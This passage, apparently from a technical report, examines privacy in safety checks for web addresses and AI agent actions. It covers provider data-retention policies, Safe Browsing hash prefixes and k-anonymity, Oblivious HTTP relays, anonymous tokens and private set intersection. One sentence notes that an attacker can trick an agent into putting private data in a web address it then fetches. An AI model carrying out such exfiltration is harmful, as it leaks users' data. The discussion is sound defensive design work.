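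The software flagged only 0.2% of the addresses. The rate among ordinary submissions is probably lower, because the researchers had searched for the kinds of sites where leaks are likely. Urlscan.io supplied 90% of the addresses and nearly two-thirds of the potential leaks, so its share of the leaks doesn't show that it is worse than the other services. When the researchers reported their findings, it asked for the leak patterns so that it could deploy fixes.

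The tools in the 2022 case were ordinary security software, not AI agents. But an agent that handles someone's email would come across many links for password resets and shared documents, and checking their full addresses would give the checker the part of each link that grants access.

### A checker that stopped taking queries

Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit, issues certificates, which browsers use to confirm that they have reached the right website. An issuer can revoke a certificate, for example after a thief steals the site's secret key. Browsers could check for this before trusting a certificate by asking a service that Let's Encrypt ran using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP).

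An OCSP check is much like a hostname check on an agent. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, explains that the certificate's issuer immediately learns which website someone is visiting and from which network address. Let's Encrypt chose not to keep that information, but Aas still saw the service as a considerable privacy risk because an issuer could keep the data by accident or the law could compel it to collect the data.

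A court that demands old logs gets nothing from a company that has deleted them. But a no-logging policy doesn't help against an order to start collecting, because the company can still read new queries as they arrive.

Let's Encrypt's promise not to keep logs would also have done little for privacy if Akamai had kept them, because servers that Akamai donated answered about nine in ten requests. At its peak in 2025, the service received about 340 billion requests a month. Akamai's servers handled over 140,000 a second, and only 15,000 a second reached Let's Encrypt's own servers.

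Let's Encrypt shut the service down on August 6, 2025. Aas gave privacy as the main reason, though the service had also taken a lot of work to run. Let's Encrypt now publishes lists of revoked certificates, which software can download and search without revealing to the issuer which site the user is visiting. Publishing a list would work better for a blocklist than for a check of whole actions, because nobody can list every email an agent shouldn't send.

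### What zero retention covers in late 2026

Zero data retention (ZDR) means that an AI provider doesn't store a customer's prompts or the model's responses after answering. OpenAI offers ZDR only to customers it approves. For other customers, it keeps logs for detecting abuse, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default.

Anthropic also approves customers individually, but its standard policy is less clear. *API and data retention* states that Anthropic doesn't retain conversation content by default, except for its most capable models. The Claude Code documentation gives 30 days as the standard retention period for commercial customers, including API users.

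"Zero" has exceptions at both companies. These were the main ones in OpenAI's terms in November 2026 and Anthropic's in December:

| Data | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged content | May keep it for up to two years | Keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse; may keep and review other flagged content after notifying the customer that a model no longer qualifies |
| Prompts to the most capable models | Requires 30-day retention unless the customer has a special arrangement | May withdraw ZDR for particular models and customers, with written notice |
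| Sessions of agents the provider hosts | Keeps transcripts until the customer deletes them | Keeps stored data until the customer deletes it |
| Data sent to outside tools | Doesn't cover it | Doesn't cover it |

Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety classifiers for ZDR customers, so it can have a record that a prompt looked suspicious without keeping the prompt. It may keep data when the law requires it.

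For external checks, the most important exclusion from zero data retention (ZDR) agreements is outside tools. A hospital might negotiate ZDR with the company that runs its model, then connect an outside safety service that receives the same conversation. The company's promise doesn't bind the safety service, so the hospital has to negotiate with that service separately.

Some checks run without logs. OpenAI lists no data retention for its moderation endpoint, which classifies content as harmful or not, and customers don't need approval for zero data retention (ZDR) to get this. The endpoint does a narrower task than checking an agent's whole action, but it shows that a company can offer a safety classifier without keeping a month of queries.

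Anthropic's 30-day rule put off some business customers, according to The Stack, and in September 2026 the company announced an alternative. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that customers can keep the monitored data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems look for misuse across many sessions and send any alerts to the customer, whose staff review them. Customers have to opt in separately to the storage, the keys and the fully automated review.

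OpenAI had previewed a similar system a few weeks earlier. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) states that OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert.

These arrangements replace part of the promise with a technical limit. If the customer holds the logs and the keys, the provider's staff can't browse the archive, and a thief who breaks into the provider's systems won't find it there. But the automated systems that analyze the data still have to read it, and the customer has to trust that those systems don't pass on more than they should.

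One version of OpenAI's system stores encrypted logs on infrastructure that OpenAI manages. Its privacy may depend more heavily on OpenAI's promise to exclude those logs from human review "unless required by applicable law." That exception suggests that someone at OpenAI could read the logs, though it might refer only to suspected child-abuse images, which OpenAI has to report.

### How much a promise is worth

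Promises do constrain checkers, and most checkers have no record like Avast's. Breaking an FTC order can cost a company up to $51,744 per violation. Business customers can write audits and deletion dates into their contracts, and they can influence a checker's policies. Anthropic announced the alternative to its retention rule about three months after imposing the rule, and designed it with more than 100 customers, including some of the largest US banks.

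Not every company that could sell or share users' histories does so. In *Not Your Average App*, Pradeep, Rao and colleagues (2022) tested 424 Android browsers and found that 19% sent most of the user's browsing history to another party. Only 3% sent it alongside personal data such as the phone's location or permanent identifiers. There doesn't seem to be a comparably documented case of a company selling or publishing what it learned from checking AI agents.

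That is only mildly reassuring, because these services are new and outsiders can't see what happens inside them. Pradeep and colleagues could measure what left a phone by watching its traffic, but not what the recipient then did with the data, which is what a checking service makes promises about. Journalists had to pose as buyers to expose the trade in Web of Trust's data.

Individuals also have less bargaining power than banks. Anthropic doesn't offer zero data retention on its consumer plans, and someone who installs a free security tool usually accepts whatever privacy policy comes with it. If the tool's maker later changes that policy, the user can uninstall the tool, but the maker still has any queries it stored.

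## Hash prefixes and k-anonymity

If a checker never receives an address, it can't sell, publish or hand it over. Google's Safe Browsing service, which warns users of Chrome, Firefox, Safari and other browsers about phishing and malware, originally received the full address of every page it checked. In the design that researchers have studied most, the browser sends Google only a short prefix of a hash (a fingerprint computed from the address), and only for a small share of pages. That research concerns people using browsers, but an agent's software could check addresses the same way before fetching them.

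Like a published list, the method works only for items a checker can list in advance, not for an email an agent has just composed.

### A lookup, step by step

Google's developer documents *URLs and Hashing* and *Local List Mode* describe the procedure in the current version of the service. Suppose a browser is about to open Google's example URL, a.b.com/1/2.html?param=1.

1. The browser normalizes the address, so that different spellings of it produce the same fingerprint. For example, it puts the hostname in lower case and drops anything after a # sign.
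2. It forms variants by removing parts of the hostname and the path. This address has eight, from the complete address down to a.b.com/ and b.com/. No address has more than 30.
3. It hashes each variant with SHA-256 and keeps the first 4 bytes (32 bits) of each result. These are the hash prefixes.
4. It compares them with a list of prefixes of unsafe addresses, which it downloaded earlier. If none match, the page opens and Google learns nothing about the visit.
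5. If any match, the browser sends those prefixes to Google, which returns the full hashes of all the unsafe addresses that begin with them.
6. The browser compares the full hashes with its own, and shows a warning only if one is identical.

If Google doesn't answer, the browser treats the page as safe, so the check fails open.

The variants let Google block a whole site, or one folder of it, with a single entry, which matters because attackers can create new addresses faster than Google can list them, as the security company Trail of Bits explains in *How safe browsing fails to protect user privacy* (2019). The short prefixes save space on the user's device. Gerbet, Kumar and Lauradoux found in *A Privacy Analysis of Google and Yandex Safe Browsing* (2015) that compressed 32-bit prefixes took up 1.3 MB, while full hashes would have taken 19.1 MB.

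Short prefixes also produce false matches, which is why the browser needs the last two steps. Eric Rescorla estimates how often this happens in Educated Guesswork's *Can we make Safe Browsing safer?* (2022). With about 3 million entries on the list and 4.3 billion possible prefixes, an innocent string has a chance of about 1 in 1,400 of matching one. A browser tests several strings per page, so Rescorla puts the rate at one page in 200 to 400. (The post assumes five to ten strings per page, which by simple division gives one page in 140 to 280.)

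At either rate, the research agent that opened about 146 addresses per task would send roughly one query or none per task, if it opened no pages that were actually on the list. A hostname check would send about 70. *Safari Safe Browsing, China, and Privacy* (2019), a blogger's roundup of a dispute over the service, argues that most of the privacy comes from the browser checking most addresses locally, and that the hashing matters less.

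### Why the browser doesn't send the whole hash

Google requires software to send exactly 4 bytes of each hash, and warns that sending more "will compromise user privacy." A full hash does little to hide a well-known address, because the checker can match it against hashes computed in advance.

A German government agency kept a secret list of about 3,000 web addresses that it considered unsuitable for children. It distributed the list as full hashes so that filtering software could use it without revealing the sites, but hackers recovered 99% of the entries, according to Gerbet and colleagues.

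Hashing does protect addresses that nobody can guess. For *WhoTracks.Me*, Karaj, Macbeth and colleagues (2018) collected data about online tracking from the browsers of more than 5 million users. The browsers sent shortened hashes of page addresses. The researchers accepted that anyone could look up the hashes of public pages, but considered it infeasible to recover a password-reset link or a link to a shared document. For addresses with a predictable structure, such as a Twitter page whose address contains a public username, the browser cut off most of the path before hashing.

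If the security tools that sent private links to urlscan.io had sent hashes instead, the links would have stayed secret.

Cutting the hash to 4 bytes helps hide which public address is being checked, because many addresses then share the same value. The checker can still hash every address it knows, but it gets a long list of possible matches.

### How many addresses share a prefix

In a prefix lookup, the anonymity set is all the addresses with the prefix the checker received. A system provides k-anonymity if every such set has at least k members.

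The definition of k-anonymity counts the members of a set but ignores how similar they are. Trail of Bits illustrates k-anonymity with a table of eight patients that omits names and rounds ages so that every patient looks like at least one other. An insurer that knows a 52-year-old Californian woman is in the table finds two records that fit her. One patient has cancer and the other has heart disease, so the insurer can't tell which illness she has but knows that it is serious.

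In its 2014 privacy notice for Chrome, Google promised that it "cannot determine the real URL" from a prefix. The argument is that the web has trillions of addresses but there are only 4.3 billion possible prefixes, so thousands of addresses share each prefix and Google can't tell which one the user opened. This works if those addresses are about equally likely, if Google can't combine one prefix with others, and if Google lists addresses only because they are dangerous.

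Gerbet and colleagues, who published a conference version of their analysis in 2016, began with the number of candidates. Using Google's report of 60 trillion known URLs in 2013, they calculated that at most 14,757 shared any one 32-bit prefix. For the 271 million registered domain names, the maximum was three. (Their text says two, but their table gives three for 2013.)

These figures are theoretical maxima, calculated from a formula for balls thrown at random into bins rather than counted from actual addresses. For full URLs, the maximum is close to the average of about 14,000 per prefix. For domain names, the maximum overstates the typical privacy. There were about 16 times as many possible prefixes as domain names, so most domain names shared their prefix with no other.

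Gerbet and colleagues still concluded that a single prefix doesn't let Google reconstruct someone's browsing, because Google can't tell whether the prefix came from a domain name or from one of thousands of longer addresses. That seems to understate what Google can infer. Educated Guesswork points out that a user is much more likely to visit facebook.com than an obscure domain with a long random name, even if both have the same prefix. The browser also tests the bare domain whenever someone opens any page on a site, but tests a page's full address only when someone opens that page. A checker that knew which sites were popular could often make a good guess.

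### When one page produces several prefixes

If two or more variants of an address match the local list, the browser sends all the matching prefixes. Two unrelated addresses have a 1 in 2^64 chance of sharing the same two prefixes, so in practice the addresses that could have produced both are all on one site.

Gerbet and colleagues use the website of PETS, a privacy conference, as their example. Its 2016 call for papers had three variants: the page itself, the 2016 folder and the home page. Together, the prefixes for the page and the home page would show a checker that the user had opened the call for papers, because no other page on the site would produce both.

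Gerbet and colleagues analyzed about 1.6 billion web addresses from a public crawl, covering a million popular domains and a million random ones, to see how common such pages are. On around 60% of the popular domains and 56% of the random ones, no two pages could be confused in this way, so two prefixes would identify any page. On the others, a checker might need more prefixes to identify the page, but two would still identify the domain. They compare the resulting privacy to that of Web of Trust, a browser add-on that collected the domains its users visited.

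Several matches for one page can have an innocent cause. If criminals have taken over a few folders of a respectable site, the list needs an entry for each folder, because blocking the whole domain would block the good pages too. When Gerbet and colleagues tested popular sites against Google's lists, they found only 27 addresses that produced two matches. They found 1,352 such addresses, on 26 domains, when they tested a near copy of Google's service run by Yandex, the Russian search company. Some belonged to different language versions of a pornography site, so Yandex could have guessed a visitor's nationality from the version they opened.

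### Entries that could track people

In a local-list system, the browser contacts the checker only about addresses that match the list, and the checker writes the list. A dishonest checker could therefore add an innocent site (Rescorla's example is facebook.com) to find out who visits it. Visitors would see no warning, because the full hashes the checker returned wouldn't match the site's.

Gerbet and colleagues went beyond the semi-honest checker that most privacy research assumes and considered a company that would tamper with its own list, or that a government could force to do so. They suggest that by adding entries for the PETS site, such a company could identify people planning to submit a paper, especially if the same browser sent queries for the call for papers and then the submission page. At the time, each query carried a cookie that identified the browser. Google said it used the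 cookie to monitor the service and catch bugs, not to track anyone.

The researchers looked for signs of tampering by asking both companies for the full hashes behind every prefix on their lists. Some prefixes, which the paper calls "orphans", had none. When a browser opens a page that matches an orphan, it contacts the company, but the company has no unsafe address to compare the page with.

| List | Prefixes | Prefixes with no full hash |
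|---|---|---|
| Google, malware | 317,807 | 36 |
| Google, phishing | 312,621 | 123 |
| Yandex, malware | 283,211 | 4,184 |
| Yandex, pornography | 99,990 | 240 |
| Yandex, phishing | 31,593 | 31,325 |
| Yandex, text-message fraud | 10,609 | 10,162 |

Gerbet and colleagues offer three possible explanations: errors or delays in updating the lists, false entries meant to confuse anyone trying to decode them, and tampering. Google had so few orphans that an error seems likely, and none matched an address in the researchers' list of popular sites, whereas 271 addresses on that list matched orphans at Yandex. Yandex's phishing list also shared only 195 prefixes with Google's, and the researchers suspected that Yandex's copies were out of date. A neglected database would explain most of this without any spying, but the orphans show that a company can put an arbitrary prefix on its list without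 revealing what it is for.

Outsiders can't easily audit the lists either. Gerbet and colleagues hashed about 107 million domain names and several million addresses from public blocklists, and looked for matches. The domain names matched 20% of Google's malware list but 2.5% of its phishing list, partly because phishing sites disappear quickly and the domain names dated from 2013. But Trail of Bits raises the same concern about any list that isn't public, since users can't check whether someone has added entries to track them.

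### Repeated queries and the dispute over Safari

In October 2019, users noticed that Apple's Safari browser could use Tencent, a Chinese internet company, as its Safe Browsing provider. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, objected in *Dear Apple, Safe Browsing might not be that safe* (2019). He argued that people open thousands of pages, so a malicious provider gets many chances to identify them. Someone who reads many related sites will gradually reveal what they are reading if the provider can link their queries, and the network address sent with each query can help it do so.

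Green didn't think Safe Browsing had ever offered complete privacy. Its purpose was to make the data providers collect less useful. Privacy advocates had accepted this from Google because it seemed unlikely to extract people's browsing histories from the data, even though it could. Green thought users deserved to be told before Apple asked them to extend the same trust to Tencent.

Trail of Bits gave an example of how a provider might link queries. Suppose Amazon's home page and shopping-cart page each happen to share a prefix with a malicious site. A provider that receives both prefixes within a few seconds can be fairly sure the user is shopping at Amazon, since few people visit two unrelated malicious sites in a row. Trail of Bits acknowledges that such a coincidence is rare.

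Its other objection, that one page often makes a browser send several related prefixes at once, overstates the problem for the version in use at the time. The browser computed all the variants but sent only those that matched the local list, and Gerbet and colleagues had found few popular pages with more than one match at Google.

Apple replied that "the actual URL of a website you visit is never shared" with the provider, and that users could turn the feature off. The statement was accurate but didn't address Green's objection about what a provider could infer without the URL. Safari used Tencent only on devices set to mainland China, which an outsider confirmed by reverse-engineering the software, according to the same blogger's roundup. The Register noted that Tencent would still see those users' IP addresses.

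Google and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had answered similar worries earlier. *How Safe Browsing works in Firefox*, written around 2016, quotes Google as promising that it used the data only to flag malicious activity and wouldn't associate requests with people's Google accounts. Like other promises about how data is used, this one is hard for outsiders to verify.

Firefox sent a few "noise" prefixes along with the real one. Gerbet and colleagues agreed that this enlarges the anonymity set when a page produces one prefix, but it does little when a page produces two, because random noise is very unlikely to contain another pair from a single page. They suggested that browsers send one prefix at a time, starting with the domain's. If the domain was on the blocklist, the browser could warn the user without sending anything about the page.

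### Passwords and unequal guesses

Services that check whether a password has appeared in a data breach provide the clearest measurement of how much a hash prefix can reveal. Have I Been Pwned, run by Troy Hunt, receives the first 20 bits of the password's hash and returns the rest of every leaked hash that starts the same way. In *Understanding Have I Been Pwned's Use of SHA-1 and k-Anonymity*, Hunt shows a prefix that returns 788 hashes. One belongs to "P@ssw0rd", which had appeared more than 83,000 times, while the other four he prints had appeared once or three times each. Although the anonymity set has 788 members, anyone guessing which password was checked would pick "P@ssw0rd".

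Li, Pal and colleagues (2019), in *Protocols for Checking Compromised Credentials*, measured how much this helps an attacker. Their co-author Junade Ali, of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, had presented the prefix query the year before in *Validating Leaked Passwords with k-Anonymity*. The team assumed that the checker, or someone who had broken into it, knew a person's username and password prefix and tried to log in to that person's account on another site.

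The team used 1.3 billion leaked username-and-password pairs. They held back 1% as targets and let the simulated attacker learn from the rest. The table shows how often the attacker guessed the passwords of people who didn't appear in the data it learned from.

| Length of prefix | Leaked passwords per prefix (average) | Guessed in 1 try | Guessed in 10 tries | Guessed in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
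| No prefix | n/a | 0.7% | 1.5% | 5.8% |
| 12 bits | 105,642 | 8.2% | 17.5% | 44.4% |
| 16 bits | 6,602 | 17.9% | 33.4% | 59.7% |
| 20 bits | 413 | 32.9% | 49.5% | 71.1% |

The attacker guessed 71.1% of passwords within 1,000 tries when given the 20-bit hash prefix that Have I Been Pwned uses, about 12 times as many as without it. There are about a million possible 20-bit prefixes, so an attacker working down a list of common passwords can skip all but roughly one in a million, because the others' hashes start with a different prefix.

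Shorter prefixes gave only limited protection. Even when more than 100,000 leaked passwords shared each prefix, the attacker's first guess was right 8.2% of the time, compared with 0.7% without a prefix. A large k gives little protection to people who choose the most popular item in the set. Each check would also have required downloading all the hashes that shared the prefix.

The attacker also had to know whose password each query was about, which Li and colleagues call a cautious assumption. When a website checks passwords for its users, the queries from many people arrive mixed together. But a checker that receives queries directly from people's devices might be able to link them to usernames through network addresses or timing.

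Li and colleagues tested two remedies. The first stores each common password under many prefixes, so that no prefix points strongly to it. In one configuration, this reduced the attacker's success within 1,000 tries to 8.0%, but each check took 527 milliseconds instead of 220 and used 558 KB of data instead of 32. The second, for services that check a username and password together, takes the prefix from the username alone. This reveals nothing about the password but makes the username easier to guess. Google planned to adopt it for its password checker, which already compared the entries themselves cryptographically but sent a 16-bit prefix that depended on the password.

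As with passwords, a few web addresses are very popular and most are rare, so an observer who knows the hash prefix has a similar advantage in guessing the full address. Li and colleagues didn't measure how large that advantage is for addresses. A password thief can confirm a guess by logging in, but a checker usually can't confirm which page someone opened. It may not need to be certain, though, if it wants to profile people.

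### What the current version sends

Version 5 of Safe Browsing still uses 4-byte prefixes, but software can now choose how often to send them. The procedure described above is the local-list mode. Google's *Real Time Mode* and *No Storage Real Time Mode* describe the alternatives.

| Mode | What the device stores | What Google receives |
|---|---|---|
| Local list | Prefixes of unsafe addresses | Only the prefixes that match the list |
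| Real-time | The same list, plus hashes of sites that are probably safe | The prefixes of all variants, for any page not covered by the safe sites |
| No-storage real-time | Only recent replies | The prefixes of all variants, for every page |

In all three modes the device can reuse recent replies instead of asking again.

Google added the real-time modes because local lists go out of date. Google's *Migration From V4* states that software using the previous version typically took 20 to 50 minutes to get the latest list, while 60% of the sites delivering attacks in 2021 lasted less than ten minutes. Google blames these delays for 25% to 30% of the phishing that Safe Browsing missed. The local list protects privacy better, but it misses many of the newest phishing sites.

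In real-time checks, the browser sends a prefix for every variant of a page outside the list of safe sites. Gerbet and colleagues' warning about several prefixes therefore applies to any such page with more than one variant, whereas it used to apply only to the few pages with more than one match on the list of unsafe sites. Trail of Bits' complaint about related prefixes was exaggerated in 2019 but is fair for real-time checks. Several prefixes may be enough to identify a page that Google already knows. For a private link that Google has never seen, they may reveal the site but not the secret part of the link.

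Google lets software send the prefixes in separate requests, or mix in random ones, up to 30 per request. Separate requests don't help much if they all arrive from the same network address at the same moment. Random prefixes have the same weakness that Gerbet and colleagues found in Firefox's noise.

An agent would probably send more real-time queries than a person, because it visits many obscure, revealing sites during research tasks, and the list of safe sites is unlikely to include them.

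The warning about tracking entries still applies to the local-list mode, where the checker still chooses which visits are reported to it. A checker has less need for such entries in the real-time modes because it already receives prefixes for many more pages. The orphan counts are more than a decade old and may not reflect either company's current lists.

Version 5 also removes some identifying details. Green had pointed out that with each query, a browser sent Google the edition of its list, which could help to tell browsers apart. Google (2025) explains, in notes to the code that Firefox uses, that queries no longer include the edition, "for improved privacy."

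Yandex allows longer prefixes, at least in its documentation. *URL and hashing* permits prefixes of 4 to 32 bytes and requires software to send whichever prefix it finds on the local list. Gerbet and colleagues calculated that no more than two known URLs shared an 8-byte prefix in 2013, so an 8-byte query would nearly always identify the page.

Software could avoid queries by downloading longer hashes. Rescorla calculates that with 16 bytes per entry, false matches would be so rare that the browser would never need to ask Google for confirmation, and the download would be at most four times as large. Firefox does this for its list of tracking companies. *How Safe Browsing works in Firefox* rejects this approach for the main lists because they are enormous and change constantly, and a downloaded list would still miss the newest phishing sites.

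For software that needs fresh answers, the remaining weakness is that Google can see who is asking. Google's *Overview* says that Safe Browsing uses network addresses only to run the service and block attacks on it, and that developers can choose to send requests through a relay run by another company, which hides those addresses from Google.

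## Relays that separate the user's identity from the query

A relay is meant to provide unlinkability, which means the checker can read a query but can't tell who sent it or whether two queries came from the same person. Hash prefixes instead hide part of the query itself.

Suppose the user who looked up a cancer clinic, a wig shop and an employment law firm had sent those checks through a busy relay. The checker would still receive all three hostnames, but they would be mixed with thousands from other people, and nothing obvious would link the three.

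Separating the user's identity from the query doesn't help when the query itself is sensitive. For example, a checker that receives a full password-reset link could use it without knowing whose it is. Hiding the query requires other methods, such as private information retrieval, which Apple combines with a relay.

### How Oblivious HTTP works

An ordinary proxy also hides the user's network address, but Thomson and Wood explain in *RFC 9458*, the internet standard for Oblivious HTTP (OHTTP), that the proxy can read any traffic the user doesn't encrypt. If the user encrypts it with TLS, the checker can link all the queries that arrive on one connection, and opening a new connection for every query is slow.

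Educated Guesswork gives an example of what a checker can learn when queries share a connection. Someone opens their own profile on a code-hosting site, then the editing page of their own blog, then another person's Instagram page. The first two addresses suggest who the user is, so the checker can link the Instagram visit to that person.

OHTTP avoids this by encrypting each query separately. The user's software must be set up to use a specific relay and a specific gateway, the checker's server that decrypts queries. It also needs the gateway's public key, which lets anyone encrypt a message that only the gateway can read.

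1. The software encrypts the query with the gateway's public key, generating new key material each time.
2. It sends the encrypted query to the relay.
3. The relay forwards it to the gateway, leaving out the user's network address.
4. The gateway decrypts the query, and the checker looks up the answer.
5. The gateway encrypts the answer so that only the user's software can read it, and sends it to the relay.
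6. The relay passes it back to the software, which decrypts it.

The relay can identify the sender but can't read the query it forwards to the checker. The checker can read the query but can trace it only to the relay. The relay can block a message but can't alter it.

With a relay, each check takes two web requests instead of one, plus some extra data and computation. According to Thomson and Wood, a relay on the path between the user and the checker adds little delay. They describe OHTTP as simpler and cheaper than Tor, an anonymity network that can give stronger guarantees.

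### Chrome's move to real-time checks

Google's *Real-time, privacy-preserving URL protection* (March 2024) announced that Chrome's standard protection would start checking addresses against a list on Google's servers. Until then, Chrome had used a local list that it updated every 30 to 60 minutes, which was often too slow because most unsafe sites lasted less than ten minutes. The list had also grown too large for some devices.

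A list on the server can include a site as soon as Google discovers it, but the browser then has to query the server about many more pages. Google therefore added a relay operated by Fastly, a company that delivers web content for other businesses. Chrome encrypts the page's hash prefixes with Google's public key. Fastly removes the user's network address and browser details, then forwards the encrypted prefixes to Google, which decrypts them. The rest of the lookup works as before.

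Combining the relay with hashing protects users more than either method alone. Without the relay, Google could link a user's prefixes over time, which was Matthew Green's objection to Safe Browsing in 2019. Google would receive full addresses, including any private links, if Chrome didn't hash them. The relay does expose the user's network address and the time of each check to Fastly, which would otherwise have no part in the visit, but Fastly can't see which page Chrome is checking.

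Chrome avoids sending a query for every page by reusing recent replies and by checking sites on its list of probably safe ones against the local list of unsafe addresses. Google's developer documentation specifies the same local check when a query fails. This is a compromise between failing open and failing closed, because the user loses the newest entries but keeps the protection of the local list. Companies whose networks block Fastly's relay get only the local list's protection.

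Google also planned to let pages load while the check was still running. This is reasonable for a person, who can see a warning before typing in a password. It would be riskier for an agent. If an attacker has tricked the agent into adding private data to a web address, the agent sends the data when it fetches the page.

Real-time checks also catch only sites Google has already confirmed as unsafe. For newer sites, or sites disguised from Google's scanners, Google recommends Chrome's Enhanced protection, which analyzes more information with machine learning. Users must opt in because it shares more of their data with Google.

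### Safe Browsing version 5 in 2026

Other developers can now use a relay with version 5 of Safe Browsing, but Google doesn't require it. Google's Safe Browsing Oblivious HTTP Gateway API lets them choose any relay provider, as long as the relay authenticates itself to Google. The gateway doesn't work with version 4.

Browsers have adopted different parts of version 5. WebView, which displays web pages inside Android apps, has used the real-time protocol since version M126, according to documentation from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Mozilla's *Firefox Security and Privacy newsletter* (2025) mentions the "upcoming decommissioning" of Google's version 4 server. Firefox began moving to version 5 in January 2026, but Mozilla's *147.0 Firefox Release* (2026) specifies the local-list mode, not the real-time one.

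A company that sells an AI agent may not be able to use Google's relay option. Google's *Permitted Use* limits Safe Browsing to non-commercial purposes and directs commercial customers to Web Risk, but the gateway's documentation covers only Safe Browsing.

Web Risk's prices could also discourage private real-time checks. According to Google Cloud's *Web Risk*, looking up plain addresses is free for the first 100,000 calls a month and then costs $0.50 per 1,000, while looking up hashes costs $50 per 1,000. A customer who keeps a local list needs few hash lookups. If false matches are as common as Educated Guesswork estimated for Safe Browsing, one page in 200 to 400, those lookups would cost about $0.13 to $0.25 per 1,000 pages. But looking up a hash for every page would cost 100 times the paid rate for plain addresses.

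### What a relay can't hide

A relay protects users only if its operator and the checker don't combine their records. Thomson and Wood therefore rule out having the same company run the relay and the gateway. If Google and Fastly compared records, they could work out who had sent each query. Users still depend on a promise, as they did with Avast, but two companies would have to break it. Someone who stole or subpoenaed one company's records would get only half the information. According to Educated Guesswork, downloading longer hashes is more private than using a relay because the user doesn't have to trust anyone to keep records separate.

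A dishonest checker could also give one user a unique public key and use it to recognize that user's queries. Google says it gives everyone the same key, and developers can test this by requesting the key with different credentials or none. Google recommends that developers fetch the key centrally and distribute it to all their users.

Someone watching the network on both sides of a relay might still match messages by their timing and size. To make this harder, the relay can delay messages, and the software can add padding to disguise their length. But delays would be a problem for agents whose checks have a deadline, such as Copilot Studio's one-second limit.

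A relay with more traffic hides each user better. The research agents that visited around 70 domains per prompt would produce a burst of checks, which could easily go unnoticed among the queries of millions of Chrome users. If the relay served only a few customers of a small agent company, the checker could probably guess that most of the burst came from one task.

A busy relay also makes it more useful to send a page's hash prefixes in separate requests, which Google allows. Google would then have to guess which prefixes belonged together, although their timing would still help it guess.

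Finally, the content of a query can identify its sender. The hostname of a company's private wiki points to that company even if the query goes through a relay. Whole-action checks contain much more information. Microsoft's sample request, for example, includes the customer's name and email address.

### Checks that identify an account

Many services require an account, which can undo the separation between the user and the query. Thomson and Wood warn that cookies and login credentials inside an encrypted query let the checker link it to other queries, even if the relay has removed the network address.

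Google's sample code for using a relay puts an API key inside the encrypted query. An API key is a code that a service issues to a developer or customer, partly to track usage. If an app's developer uses one key for everybody, the key reveals only which app sent the query, but separate keys reveal which customer sent it. LevelBlue's *Setting Up Google API keys for Safe Browsing support in WebMarshal*, written for users of the company's web filter, states that Google's terms require a unique key for each customer who uses Web Risk. A large company's key covers many employees, but a self-employed person's key effectively identifies that person.

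Copilot Studio identifies the customer to the outside safety service in two ways. According to Microsoft's setup guide, it authenticates through an application that the customer registers in Entra, and Microsoft's sample request contains codes for the company, the agent, the employee and the conversation. A relay would hide the network address that the request came from, but that address is presumably Microsoft's, because Copilot Studio sends the request rather than the employee's computer. A relay would therefore add almost no privacy unless Microsoft also removed the codes.

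Some of those codes are useful to the checker. CrowdStrike compares each tool call with the customer's policy rules, so it has to know which customer sent the call. Microsoft says administrators can use logs of the checks to find vulnerable agents, which would be difficult if the logs didn't record which agent made each call. The employee's code seems less necessary for reaching a verdict, although a company investigating an incident would probably want it.

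Hostname checks are better suited to a relay. *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* describes an outsider's October 2025 test in which Anthropic's hostname service answered a plain request that contained no account credential. The service evidently didn't need to know which account a request came from, though the test doesn't show whether Claude Code's own requests included a credential. If they didn't, a relay could make it hard for Anthropic to link hostnames to a particular company using Amazon Bedrock.

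### Anonymous tokens

A checker may still want to restrict its service to paying customers, or limit how often each one can use it. Anonymous tokens let users prove they are entitled to send a query without revealing who they are. In Privacy Pass, the best-known system, the user's software creates a random token and disguises it mathematically. An issuer, which may know the user's account, signs the disguised token. The software then removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on a token the issuer has never seen. When the user sends the token with a query, the checker can confirm that the token is genuine and hasn't been used before, but can't trace it to an account.

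Separating the user's identity from the query makes abuse harder to handle. Services often detect excessive use by counting requests from each network address, which a relay hides. An issuer can limit how many tokens it gives each account, but if someone misuses the service, the checker can't tell which other tokens belong to that person, so it can't cancel them.

The relay can help limit abuse, since it knows who is sending the queries. Thomson and Wood describe relays that slow down or block users who send too many requests, sometimes after a warning from the checker. But if the relay blocks abusive users, the anonymity set shrinks, because the checker learns that everyone who still gets through isn't on the blocked list. Responding to the checker's complaints about particular queries could also expose who sent them.

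Educated Guesswork suggests that tokens may not be worth the trouble for blocklist lookups. Looking up an address takes so little work that verifying a token might take more, and because most requests are legitimate, the checker would usually have to do both. Abuse may not be a serious problem when each lookup takes so little work.

Cost is less of an objection for whole-action checks. If a language model has to read a long conversation to judge an email, verifying a token adds very little to the cost. But the token won't keep the sender anonymous if the email contains their name.

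## Private set intersection

A relay hides who sent a query, but the checker can still read it. Private set intersection (PSI) lets two parties find out what their data have in common without showing each other the rest. In a safety check, the user's software would learn whether an address is on the checker's blocklist without the checker learning the address.

A checker could give users the same privacy by publishing its list, as Let's Encrypt did with revoked certificates. PSI is for lists the checker wants to keep secret, such as a database of stolen passwords or the German agency's list of sites unsuitable for children. Hackers recovered the agency's list from its hashes. With PSI, they would have had to query the agency for each guess.

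### Who learns what

Falzon's slides for Falzon and Tang (2025), in *Learning from Functionality Outputs*, give a small example in which Alice holds the items a, b, c, f and g, and Bob holds a, b, d, e and f. They have three items in common. What Alice learns depends on which variant of PSI they use.

| Variant | What Alice learns |
|---|---|
| Common items | a, b and f |
| Number of common items (PSI cardinality) | 3 |
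| Sum over the common items | The total of some value attached to a, b and f, such as money spent, and usually the number 3 |
| Single item | Whether one item, such as e, is in Bob's set |

Companies use the sum to measure advertising. A shop and an advertising platform can work out how much people spent after clicking an ad, without exchanging customer lists.

The single-item form is closest to a blocklist check. Thomas, Pullman and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting accounts from credential stuffing with password breach alerting*, describe it as PSI in which the user's set has one member and the server learns nothing. They note that PSI doesn't usually include the second condition. That condition matters a lot for safety checks, because a checker that learned the result would know about every visit to a site on its list.

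All these variants look for exact matches, so like hash prefixes they suit web addresses but not whole actions.

### Comparing items without showing them

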